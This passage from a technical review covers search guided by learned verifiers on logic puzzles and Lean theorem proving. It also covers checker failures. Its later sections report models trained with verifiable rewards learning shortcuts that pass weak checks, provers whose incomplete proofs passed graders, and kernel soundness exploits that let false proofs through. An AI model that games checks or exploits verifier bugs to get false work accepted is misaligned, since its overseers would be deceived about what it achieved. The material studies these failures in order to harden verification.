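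The team sampled up to 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o and compared three ways of choosing one. A perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever there is one, so its accuracy equals coverage. Voting picks the answer whose individual entries are most common among all the answers. The third method picks the answer a reward model scores highest.

| Method | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
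|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Reward model, 32 answers | 77.8% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Voting, 32 answers | 84.1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Voting, 128 answers | 84.7% | 32.1% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Perfect selector, 32 answers | 98.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% | 2.5% |
| Perfect selector, 128 answers | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |

The third size group contains 200 puzzles. GPT-4o produced at least one correct answer among 32 for 56 puzzles, but the reward model selected a correct answer for only 9 and voting for 14. Increasing the number of answers from 32 to 128 raised coverage in this group by 21 points but voting accuracy by only half a point.

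A learned verifier could do better than this reward model, which was a general model for judging chat answers and scored whole answers instead of steps. Selecting with it solved seven fewer of the smallest puzzles than using a single answer, but this is weak evidence that selection did harm. GPT-4o wrote the single answer by taking the most likely token each time, whereas the 32 candidates were random samples and may have been slightly worse on average.

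The perfect selector is a practical option for these puzzles. Each has exactly one solution, so a program can accept any answer that satisfies every clue, without an answer key. But the program needs the clues in a form it can read, and translating them from English could introduce new errors. On the largest puzzles, even a perfect selector leaves 93% unsolved because GPT-4o almost never produces a correct answer.

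A better generator helped more than extra samples. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, solved 81.0% of all the puzzles in the best of three runs. GPT-4o reached 69.1% with 128 answers per puzzle and a perfect selector.

### Widening the search under a learned guide

Few studies seem to test a learned guide under much wider search on logic puzzles, and knights-and-knaves puzzles, where some speakers always lie, seem especially understudied. Some of the studies that do vary width use an exact check, so they can't reveal verifier errors. Qin and colleagues sampled many independent answers to Sudoku and to Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can vary, and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right. This measure, called coverage, rose steadily with each doubling of compute. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Cyclic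 Diffusion Search* (2025) guides its Sudoku search by the share of entries that match the answer key, so its guide has no errors.

Other studies use a learned guide but only narrow beams. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) uses a trained predictor to guide its tree search. Widening the beam from one to three raised accuracy on a set of board-game logic questions from 34% to 46%, and wider beams added little. Dalal and colleagues tried beams of up to four on a benchmark that includes logic and science questions.

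In *VFScale*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared many more candidates, up to 321 for each Sudoku. Their generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole grid in many small steps. The same model gives each grid an "energy", which should be lower for grids closer to a correct solution, and the search used this energy as its score. The test puzzles were harder than the training puzzles because they had fewer given digits.

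With the standard training method, the lowest-energy grid among 321 candidates was correct for 28.1% of puzzles. Guiding the choice with the answer key raised this only to 29.7%. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test set had 128 puzzles and that the difference was two puzzles. The energy score was therefore nearly as good as a perfect selector, and the main limit was how often the candidates included a correct grid. On large mazes, with 161 candidates, the gap was larger, at 10.9% with the energy score and 17.2% with the answer key.

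The team then changed the training to make the energy a better guide and compared three searches that used the same amount of compute. The first ranked finished grids, as best-of-N does. The second used tree search from the start. The third kept many separate candidates through the early, noisy stages and switched to tree search later.

| Sudoku candidates (N) | Tree search throughout | Ranking finished grids | Late tree search |
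|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| 41 | 8.6% | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| 161 | 12.5% | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| 321 | 13.3% | 39.1% | 43.0% |

None of these searches showed lasting over-optimisation, but the same learned score worked far better when used late than early. The team explains that scores are less accurate while a grid is still mostly noise, so an early tree search can discard promising candidates. Cinquin and colleagues found similarly weak early scores in maths. On mazes, using tree search throughout did as well as ranking, at 70.3% with 161 candidates, while using it only late reached 88.3%. The result may not apply directly to language models, which add one deduction at a time instead of revising the whole solution at every step.

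### Training a PRM on exact labels

Exact checkers can also label the steps used to train a PRM, which can then judge reasoning in ordinary English. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* describes one version of this method, called FoVer. FoVer uses Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

Suppose a puzzle gives three facts: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. To check a step, Z3 searches for a case where the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. If there is no such case, the step is valid. The step "A is true and A implies B, so B is true" passes. The step "B is true and A implies B, so C is true" fails, because those premises allow C to be false. C does follow from the puzzle's facts, but the step should have used "B implies C" instead of "A implies B".

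The team labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half of the 40,000 came from logic problems checked by Z3 and half from maths proofs checked by Isabelle. The team trained two small language models as PRMs on these steps and tested them on ordinary written problems. The models became better at detecting errors in maths solutions. The chance of scoring a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for the model based on Llama, and from 76% to 86% for the one based on Qwen.

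The improvement in choosing answers was smaller. With seven candidates per problem, average accuracy on written logic problems rose from 48.9% to 50.6% with the Llama PRM and from 54.2% to 56.6% with the Qwen PRM, but neither gain was statistically significant. The gains on maths, 1.7 and 1.4 points, were both significant. On three unfamiliar tasks, such as working out when someone had free time, the Llama PRM gained 6 points and the Qwen PRM gained 1. The skill transfers from formal to informal reasoning, but seven candidates are too few to show whether it would persist in a wide search.

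The exact labels can also make a PRM too strict. One correct maths solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, but training lowered the Llama model's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68. A search that ranks solutions by their lowest step score could wrongly reject this one.

These labels also mark whether a step is correct, not whether it can still lead to a solution. In the Game of 24, they would mark both 13 − 9 = 4 and 13 + 10 = 23 as correct. A PRM trained on such labels can extend rule checking to text that programs can't read, but a search would still need another way to avoid dead ends.

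### A check that tests too little

An exact program can still check the wrong thing. A Game of 24 checker that evaluated the expression but ignored which numbers it used would accept 12 + 12 in every game. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a test of logical reasoning.

Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on). Some answers looked more like rules but still identified each eastbound train individually, by naming a car that only that train had.

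The team tested for this by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A list of names fails this second check, while a rule about red cars still works. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks, with one answer per task.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only before renaming | Share of accepted answers with a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 99% |
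| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 4% |

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini find more general rules, but it also produced more lists. The experiment did not sample many candidates, but its results imply that a search that stopped at the first answer to pass the original check would usually return a list when the generator was GPT-5 nano.

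Helff and colleagues link these shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards those that pass. Models trained without it produced no shortcuts, and neither did some models trained with it, including Olmo 3 32B. A later version of Olmo 3 32B with longer training produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks. The team had to assume how the GPT-5 models were trained.

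A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these tasks, one with the original check and the other with the renamed one. For the copy trained with the original check, rewards under the two checks began to diverge after about 250 training steps, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the renamed check.

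Renaming closes this gap but might leave others. A long rule that described every eastbound train by its colours and cargo would still pass after renaming, yet it might fail on any new train. The task asks for a minimal rule, so a complete check would also need to test whether a shorter rule fits.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with computer access rules, for which they could calculate the exact reasons behind every decision. A model had to explain why a rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered, such as the user's role. One partial check tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Adding unnecessary features never makes an explanation fail this check, so it can't detect padding.

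Before training, the team tested this check on pairs of explanations of different quality, and it scored the worse one higher 21% of the time. When they trained a model against it, the check's score rose to 0.94, while an exact score of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one example from late in training, the model named eight features when only three determined the decision. Training against the exact check instead raised the exact score to 0.87. Random errors in the check weakened the training but did not lead the model to pad its explanations.

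## Proof search in Lean, where a learned critic guides and a checker decides

Searches for Lean proofs usually split the verifier's work between two programs. A learned model, the critic, scores partial proofs, and the search uses those scores to choose which to continue. Lean then checks every finished proof, and only this check determines whether the proof counts. The search wastes compute on partial proofs that the critic overrates and may never find a proof if the critic underrates a partial version of it, but neither error can make Lean accept a false proof.

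Lean's check keeps the search from accepting decoys, which are wrong solutions that a learned verifier scores above every correct one. In the earlier example, decoys cut accuracy to 37% at 1,000 samples. Lean would reject each decoy and the search would try the next candidate, so the success rate would equal coverage, which was over 99.9%.

### One proof, tactic by tactic

Lean proofs consist largely of tactics, commands that replace the current goal with zero or more new goals. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate this with a proof that, for whole numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Their proof begins with induction on k. The other three opening tactics in the table are invented to show what else can happen.

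| Opening move | Lean's response | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the assumption n ≤ m as the proof | Rejected, because it doesn't match the goal | No new goal |
| Prove that the two sides are equal | Accepted, with the new goal n + k = m + k | Unprovable, since it is false for n = 2 and m = 3 |
| Rewrite n + k as k + n | Accepted, with the new goal k + n ≤ m + k | Provable, but no easier than before |
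| Use induction on k | Accepted, with two new goals | Both provable in three more moves |

Lean supplies only the middle column. When it accepts a tactic, it confirms that proving all the new goals would prove the old one. This holds even for the second move, because equal numbers also satisfy ≤. Lean doesn't check whether the new goals are provable or worth pursuing.

After the induction move, the first goal is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Lean accepts the assumption n ≤ m as its proof, because adding zero changes nothing. The second goal is n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as an assumption. A library theorem removes the 1 from both sides, and the goal then matches the assumption, so no goals remain. Lample and colleagues also ran Lean's kernel after each tactic, because a tactic can build a faulty proof that only the kernel catches.

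The critic has to estimate the last column. A critic that overrated rearrangements such as k + n ≤ m + k could use up the whole search budget on them, since a goal has endless equivalent forms. Lample and colleagues note that provers often generate tactics that lead to unprovable goals, then waste much of their search on those goals.

### Early critics

HyperTree Proof Search adapted MCTS to tactics that create several goals. Because the proof needs all of them, the search selects a whole partial proof and works on all its open goals, instead of following one path down the tree. The critic estimates the probability of proving each goal, and the search multiplies these estimates. If a tactic creates two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, its value is 0.09, so one unlikely goal gives the tactic a low value even when the other is easy. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the goals are independent.

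The search sets a goal's value to zero if Lean rejects every tactic the generator proposed for it. This can be a false reject, since a tactic the generator didn't propose might have worked.

Lample and colleagues tested the critic on theorems from Metamath, another proof system, and on 160 mathematical identities in their own environment. With the critic, the system proved 57.4% of the Metamath test theorems and 78.1% of the identities. Without the critic, it proved 52.2% and 65.6%. The searches also produced training data for the generator, so these differences include the benefit of better data.

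The critic's training also mattered. The team trained one version to give zero to every goal that an earlier search had left unproved. With this critic, the search proved 63.1% of the identities, which was just four identities fewer than with no critic but 24 fewer than with the better-trained critic. The team explains that the zeros were too pessimistic, because many of those goals were provable. On the Metamath test theorems, the two critics did equally well.

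In *HUNYUANPROVER*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) used best-first search with a 7-billion-parameter prover, always extending the partial proof with the highest score. They warned that any bias or misjudgement in the critic carries over to this search, because it visits each partial proof only once and has no other guidance. They also tried a form of MCTS that can return to a partial proof it has already extended.

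Their most successful critic estimated how many tactics a proof still needed. It first chose a broad range and then narrowed it, because an exact count is hard to predict. They tested it on the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems written in Lean. Best-first search proved 167 of them with this critic and 158 when it ranked partial proofs by the generator's confidence.

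The budget allowed up to 600 searches per theorem, each with 400 rounds of eight tactics, or about 1.9 million tactics. A learned critic can therefore still help in a very wide search when Lean checks the results. But the team compared the two rankings at only one budget, so the result doesn't show whether the critic's benefit grew or shrank as the search widened. The comparison also didn't test the warning directly, because the MCTS runs used a different critic.

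### Adding Lean's verdict to the critic's score

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, search over proof plans in ordinary English instead of Lean goals. In their main experiments, one language model plays three roles:

- **Decomposer:** proposes the next step of the plan, such as splitting the problem into even and odd cases.
- **Critic:** rates the usefulness of that step from 0 to 100. The search averages five ratings.
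- **Generator:** writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far.

In each of four rounds, the search selects a plan, the decomposer writes four possible next steps, and the generator writes the same number of proofs for each step. Two proofs per step make 32 attempts in total. Each step then earns

reward = average critic rating/100 + share of its proofs that Lean accepts

A step rated 80 with no accepted proof gets a reward of 0.8, while a step rated 40 with one accepted proof out of two gets 0.9. The search averages these rewards up the tree, as usual in MCTS, and uses them to choose which branch to explore next. The generator never receives Lean's error messages.

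The table shows the share of miniF2F theorems proved with 32 attempts, averaged over five runs. In the critic-only version, the reward leaves out Lean's verdict.

| Generator | Independent attempts | Critic-only search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

The gains were larger on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the full search solved 26 of 659 problems in 32 attempts, compared with 18 for independent attempts. With 128 attempts, it solved 36, compared with 22. Each count comes from a single run. None of this generator's accepted proofs failed Vamshi and Yang's audit for hidden gaps.

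The method as described doesn't explain how Lean's verdicts could undo the harm that search seems to do in the critic-only results. Lean's part of the reward stays at zero until Lean accepts a complete proof, and by then the theorem is solved. Until then, the critic-only version and the version that also uses Lean's verdicts both have only the critic's ratings to guide them, so they should have the same chance of finding a first proof. The gaps of 2.6 and 3.4 points between them are large compared with the variation between runs, so the two versions probably differed in some other way as well.

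The rising PutnamBench counts are also weak evidence of how the critic performs under heavier search. Vamshi and Yang went from 32 attempts to 128 by having the generator write eight proofs per step instead of two. The critic still rated only 16 steps, so the search put hardly any more pressure on its ratings.

The choice of critic affected the miniF2F result. With Goedel-Prover in the other two roles, using DeepSeek-Prover as the critic raised the result from 84.2% to 86.1%, while using a third prover, Kimina, lowered it to 82.7%. The best and worst critics differed by about eight theorems.

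### A critic that saves money but loses proofs

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes much fuller use of Lean's output. Its program first samples five complete proofs per theorem. If Lean rejects all five, the program keeps the steps before each error and searches for ways to finish from there. The language model's input includes which attempts failed, the line where each failed, and what Lean reported.

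One miniF2F problem concerns a number n greater than 10 that is both a square, x², and a cube, t³. The task is to prove that n is at least 64. All five first attempts assumed that n was below 64 and correctly derived x < 8, but then failed to prove t < 4. Lean's error message identified that step, so the search kept the steps before it. The next attempt proved t < 4 by noting that if t were at least 4, t³ would be at least 64. It then ruled out the few remaining values of x and t.

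The critic in VERITAS is a language model that ranks partial proofs and estimates whether each theorem is worth a full search. Theorems with an estimated chance of success below 10% get two rounds of search instead of ten. Acharya and colleagues removed parts of the program one at a time and ran each version on the miniF2F test set with two inexpensive general-purpose models. The costs are for the search phase over the whole set.

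| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cost | GPT-6 Luna | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples, no search | 175 proved | none | 149 proved | none |
| Full program | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |
| No critic | 213 | $1.08 | 207 | $1.72 |
| No error messages shown to the model | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |
| One round of search | 204 | $0.24 | 189 | $0.42 |

Removing the critic made the search more expensive but did not reduce the total number of proofs. The extra proof with Claude Haiku is within normal variation, since three runs of the full program proved between 212 and 214 theorems. The five extra proofs with GPT-6 Luna are less likely to be normal variation, because the full program never proved more than 204. They probably include theorems that the critic had wrongly rated as unpromising. These five proofs cost 36 cents, or about 7 cents each, compared with less than 3 cents for an average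 proof from the full search.

Most of the critic's low estimates were sound. With Claude Haiku, the search proved 2 of the 23 theorems rated below 10% and 25 of the 35 rated higher. The low-rated theorems had a smaller search budget, which could explain some of the difference, but three other methods that used their full budgets on those theorems proved at most two of them.

The critic also labeled some theorems false as written, 9 with one model and 12 with the other. Lean accepted a proof of one of them. If the critic's labels had been final, the program would have lost that proof.

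These searches were too small to test the critic's rankings much. The search trees held an average of only five partial proofs with Claude Haiku and three with GPT-6 Luna. The search found more than two thirds of its additional proofs by the end of the first round.

### How pass rates grow with attempts

Because Lean checks every attempt, more attempts can't lower a prover's pass rate, though the gains can level off. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* over a wide range of attempt counts. Their 671-billion-parameter model wrote each complete proof independently, with no critic.

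| Attempts per theorem | miniF2F theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 32 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% |

Each doubling added about four percentage points up to 32 attempts, and each further doubling added less than one. Going from 32 to 8,192 attempts took 256 times as much sampling and proved about 16 more theorems. On PutnamBench, where the model still failed on most problems, going from 32 to 1,024 attempts raised the number solved from 22 to 49 out of 658.

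By 2026, much smaller models could reach similar miniF2F scores. Vamshi and Yang's search reached 87.1% with an 8-billion-parameter generator and 256 attempts. But scores from different papers are hard to compare because updates to Lean's mathematical library can break proofs that rely on older versions. Vamshi and Yang cite a test in which the same model proved 90% of miniF2F with an older version of the library and 80% with a newer one.

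In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) test more cleanly whether a learned guide keeps helping as the budget grows. They trained two provers to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. At each step, the search either starts a new proof or picks a failed one to repair. One version picks at random, and in the other a learned value model makes some choices more likely. The table shows how many of PutnamBench's 660 problems each version solved.

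| Generator and method | 64 attempts | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 8B, new proofs only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimina 8B, repair with random choice | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Kimina 8B, repair with learned guide | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Goedel-V2 32B, new proofs only | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Goedel-V2 32B, repair with random choice | 63 | 80 | 104 |
| Goedel-V2 32B, repair with learned guide | 63 | 82 | 110 |

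Most of the gain came from learning to repair proofs. Extra training on correct proofs alone raised the results at 256 attempts only to 16 and 44. The learned guide helped solve a few more problems, and its lead over random choice didn't shrink as the budget grew. In Snell and colleagues' maths experiments, by contrast, the lead of PRM-guided beam search over best-of-N shrank and often reversed.

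Lean's final check probably explains part of this difference, but the search rule may also have helped. The value model only changes the probability of choosing each failed proof, so a low score never rules one out, whereas in beam search it can. The value model's lead is also small enough that some of it could be due to chance.

Large commercial systems have solved nearly all of the benchmark's problems, so a larger budget can hardly raise the count. In the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' *Compile to Compress*, a system called Aleph solved 500 problems with a budget of $100, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. The last figure exceeds 660 because some entries include problems from the 2025 competition.

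### Judging Lean proofs without running Lean

A critic has access to many of the same signs of quality as a human reader, such as a sensible plan or a familiar technique. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use such signs to tell valid Lean proofs from invalid ones. It contains 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect. Some incorrect proofs contain a single small change. Others include comments defending a bad argument, or hide the error in a long, sophisticated-looking derivation.

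In one test, a model scored each proof in a pair separately and got credit if the correct one scored higher. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 70.1% of pairs. In the other test, the model saw both proofs together and had to choose the correct one in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 59.8%.

Models built to write Lean proofs did much worse, scoring at most 24.4% on the second test. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 95% of the time when that proof came first and 10% when it came second, so the model mostly chose whichever proof came first. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers learn mainly from correct proofs and get little practice at finding errors.

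Some general-purpose judges relied on superficial signs. CompassJudger-14B found every error in which Python code replaced the Lean proof, but only 2% of the errors in long, elaborate proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was more consistent, finding between 46% and 72% of the errors of each type.

Even a judge with the best of these scores would be a poor substitute for Lean in a wide search. Suppose one proof in a pool of 32 is valid, and a judge ranks a valid proof above an invalid one 70% of the time. If the errors in its scores are normally distributed and independent, it would rank the valid proof first only about 12% of the time, while Lean would identify it every time. A judge might do better on ordinary failed proofs, because the errors in the benchmark's proofs are deliberately hard to spot. Newer models may also do better, since all those tested date from 2025 or earlier.

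A low score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a model would be a bad critic. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a finished proof is valid, which Lean can already determine. A critic has to judge which unfinished proofs are promising, and the benchmark contains no unfinished proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B strongly prefers the first proof, yet it was the most successful critic in Vamshi and Yang's search.

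## When the proof checker or the formal statement is wrong

Using Lean as the final check protects a search from the critic's mistakes, but not from errors in Lean itself or in the formal statement of the problem.

A proof that the kernel checks and accepts establishes only the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this check is one stage of a longer process. Before the kernel runs, a person or a language model has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation may be wrong. Afterwards, other software reports the result, and it may report success even though the kernel never checked the proof. The kernel may also have a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof.

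Any of these errors can violate the assumption that the final check has no false accepts. This matters most on problems the generator almost never solves.

### Proofs that the kernel never checked

Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", a placeholder that lets them work on the rest first. Lean normally warns about the gap and records it as an assumption called sorryAx. Programs that grade provers often check only that a proof compiles and doesn't contain the placeholder.

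*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, May 2025) describes incomplete proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had passed as complete. One of Lean's tactics could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean 4.9.0 dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel and reported no problem. Lean users found at least three such proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two by the 7-billion-parameter model for PutnamBench problems.

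These false proofs came from ordinary proof search, not from an attempt to find bugs. Reinforcement learning on the checker's output can make such exploits more common, as it did with the shortcuts in the train puzzles. One participant in the discussion of Rute's post expected this to happen with every prover trained this way, and advised developers to use the strictest available check during training.

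Vamshi and Yang later counted such proofs in their own experiments, which used Lean 4.15.0. That version still accepted some of them, and Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms (unproved assumptions) behind the theorem, and they removed the proof only if it depended on sorryAx. If a removed proof also contained the pattern known from the earlier cases, they deleted that pattern and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

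The table shows the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 659 PutnamBench problems, with independent attempts and with the team's tree search over proof plans.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Invalid | Genuine | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| MCTS | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
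| MCTS | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

Without the audit, quadrupling the number of independent attempts would seem to have solved five more problems. The real gain was one.

MCTS produced more invalid proofs than independent sampling, but also more valid ones. At 128 attempts, the share of invalid proofs was almost the same for both methods. At 32 attempts it was higher for MCTS, but the counts are small and come from single runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search procedure. They suggest that MCTS could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already writes them, without introducing a new kind.

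A false accept could still misdirect this search, because it raises the step's reward and draws later rounds towards the same branch. The misdirection can't inflate the unaudited total, but it could take attempts away from a branch that would have led to a genuine proof.

The audit found no invalid proofs from the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, on any of the four benchmarks. DeepSeek-Prover sometimes wrote the suspicious pattern on miniF2F and on two sets of physics problems, but none of those attempts produced an invalid proof that compiled. The team suggests that on the physics problems, the model lacked the subject knowledge to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs.

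Lean users can also bypass the kernel for part of a proof by running a calculation as compiled code and trusting the result. This can be much faster, but it requires trusting Lean's whole compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text operation whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition for an extreme input. Trail of Bits used the mismatch to write a false proof of the theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the usual marks of success beside it. The company had found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review, so this did not come from ordinary proof search either.

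### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug is harder to detect, because the kernel has accepted the proof and the list of axioms can look normal. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs that allowed a proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. In Lean's logic, a proof of False can be turned into a proof of any other statement.

The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI assistance. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gave the history in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

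The kernel did not check one part of certain data-type definitions, which allowed an invalid expression. The error was in the program, not in the logic it implements. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the latest version no longer had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

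This was one of several kernel bugs people found with AI that summer. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describe an earlier one, and its notes on *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describe three more. The table also mentions comparator, Lean's official tool for checking untrusted proofs, and lean4lean, a third kernel.

| Fixed in 2026 | Bug | Found by | Check that catches it |
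|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Missing check on some data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Current version of nanoda |
| 21 August | Comparisons whose results depended on earlier ones | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Incomplete test for whether an expression is a proposition | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
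| 21 August | Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | Nanoda |

No prover found any of these bugs by accident while trying to solve ordinary problems. Only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's usual checks, could trigger the Collatz bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, Selsam's three bugs also required deliberately constructed input. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* adds that Kumar used the Collatz "disproof" in the launch of his company, whose proof checker, Candle, has been formally verified.

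A search that lets the generator write only ordinary tactic proofs is therefore unlikely to find such bugs, however many attempts it makes. The risk is greater if the generator can write arbitrary Lean programs and receives a reward for every accepted proof. Rute (2025) wrote in December 2025 that AI had rarely exploited quirks in Lean. AI models helped find kernel bugs the following summer, but people had directed them to, so these discoveries don't show how often models would find such bugs unprompted.

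People who reviewed Kumar's proof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The post about the bug records a bet that, within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes in response to the Collatz episode.

### Stronger checks and what they miss

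*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones, whatever the intentions of the people using them. It recommends a series of increasingly strict checks, which the table lists together with independent kernels.

| Check | What it adds | What it can still miss |
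|---|---|---|
| Building without errors | Catches ordinary mistakes and visible gaps | Gaps that Lean fails to report |
| Listing the axioms | Reveals hidden gaps, extra assumptions and reliance on compiled code | Kernel bugs and malformed data |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that Lean never stored, and malformed data |
| Comparator | Isolates the build and compares the theorem with a trusted statement | Bugs in the kernel it uses |
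| Independent kernels | Catch bugs that only one kernel has | Bugs that several kernels share |

The DeepSeek-Prover bug shows that even a simple check needs care. Rute explained that listing the axioms in Lean 4.9.0 would have exposed the false proofs, but Lean would have reported an error that the theorem didn't exist instead of listing the placeholder axiom sorryAx. A grading program that searched the output only for sorryAx could have missed this. Running lean4checker alone would also have failed to catch the false proofs, because Lean had never stored the theorem.

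In another post, Rute (2025) argued that a strict checker should work out the axioms itself, because Lean's command for listing them is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, defeated several of these checks at once with a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof contained a kind of malformed number that the kernel assumes can't exist, so the kernel accepted two contradictory facts about it. The list of axioms looked normal, and the proof passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, another tool for comparing a proof with a reference statement. A person found this exploit by deliberately looking for bugs, and SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours.

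Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, which limits what the untrusted code can do, then writes the result out as text and reads it back in instead of loading the stored proof data directly. That conversion turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, which removed the contradiction, so Comparator rejected the proof. Comparator also checks that the proof establishes the statement in a trusted file, which prevents a prover from passing by changing the theorem.

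But comparator still depends on a kernel that can detect a false proof, because copying the proof cleanly doesn't correct it. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirm that the Collatz bug could be exploited through comparator. Its notes on *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list five soundness problems, including the two fixed in July, and report that two of the five affected comparator users.

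Comparator can also run nanoda, but Lean's sample settings leave that option off. Turning it on helps most when the two kernels have different bugs, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each, as the Collatz proof did. It helps less when the kernels share a design. For example, lean4lean had the same data-type bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the official kernel's code. Nanoda, despite its separate code, accepted the false proof based on the incomplete test for propositions.

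Checking proofs with a second kernel need not be very slow. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reported that the lean4lean kernel was 20% to 50% slower than the official one and could check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, Carneiro could also prove parts of it correct. A full proof would protect against more bugs in its code, but not against a fault in the software that runs it.

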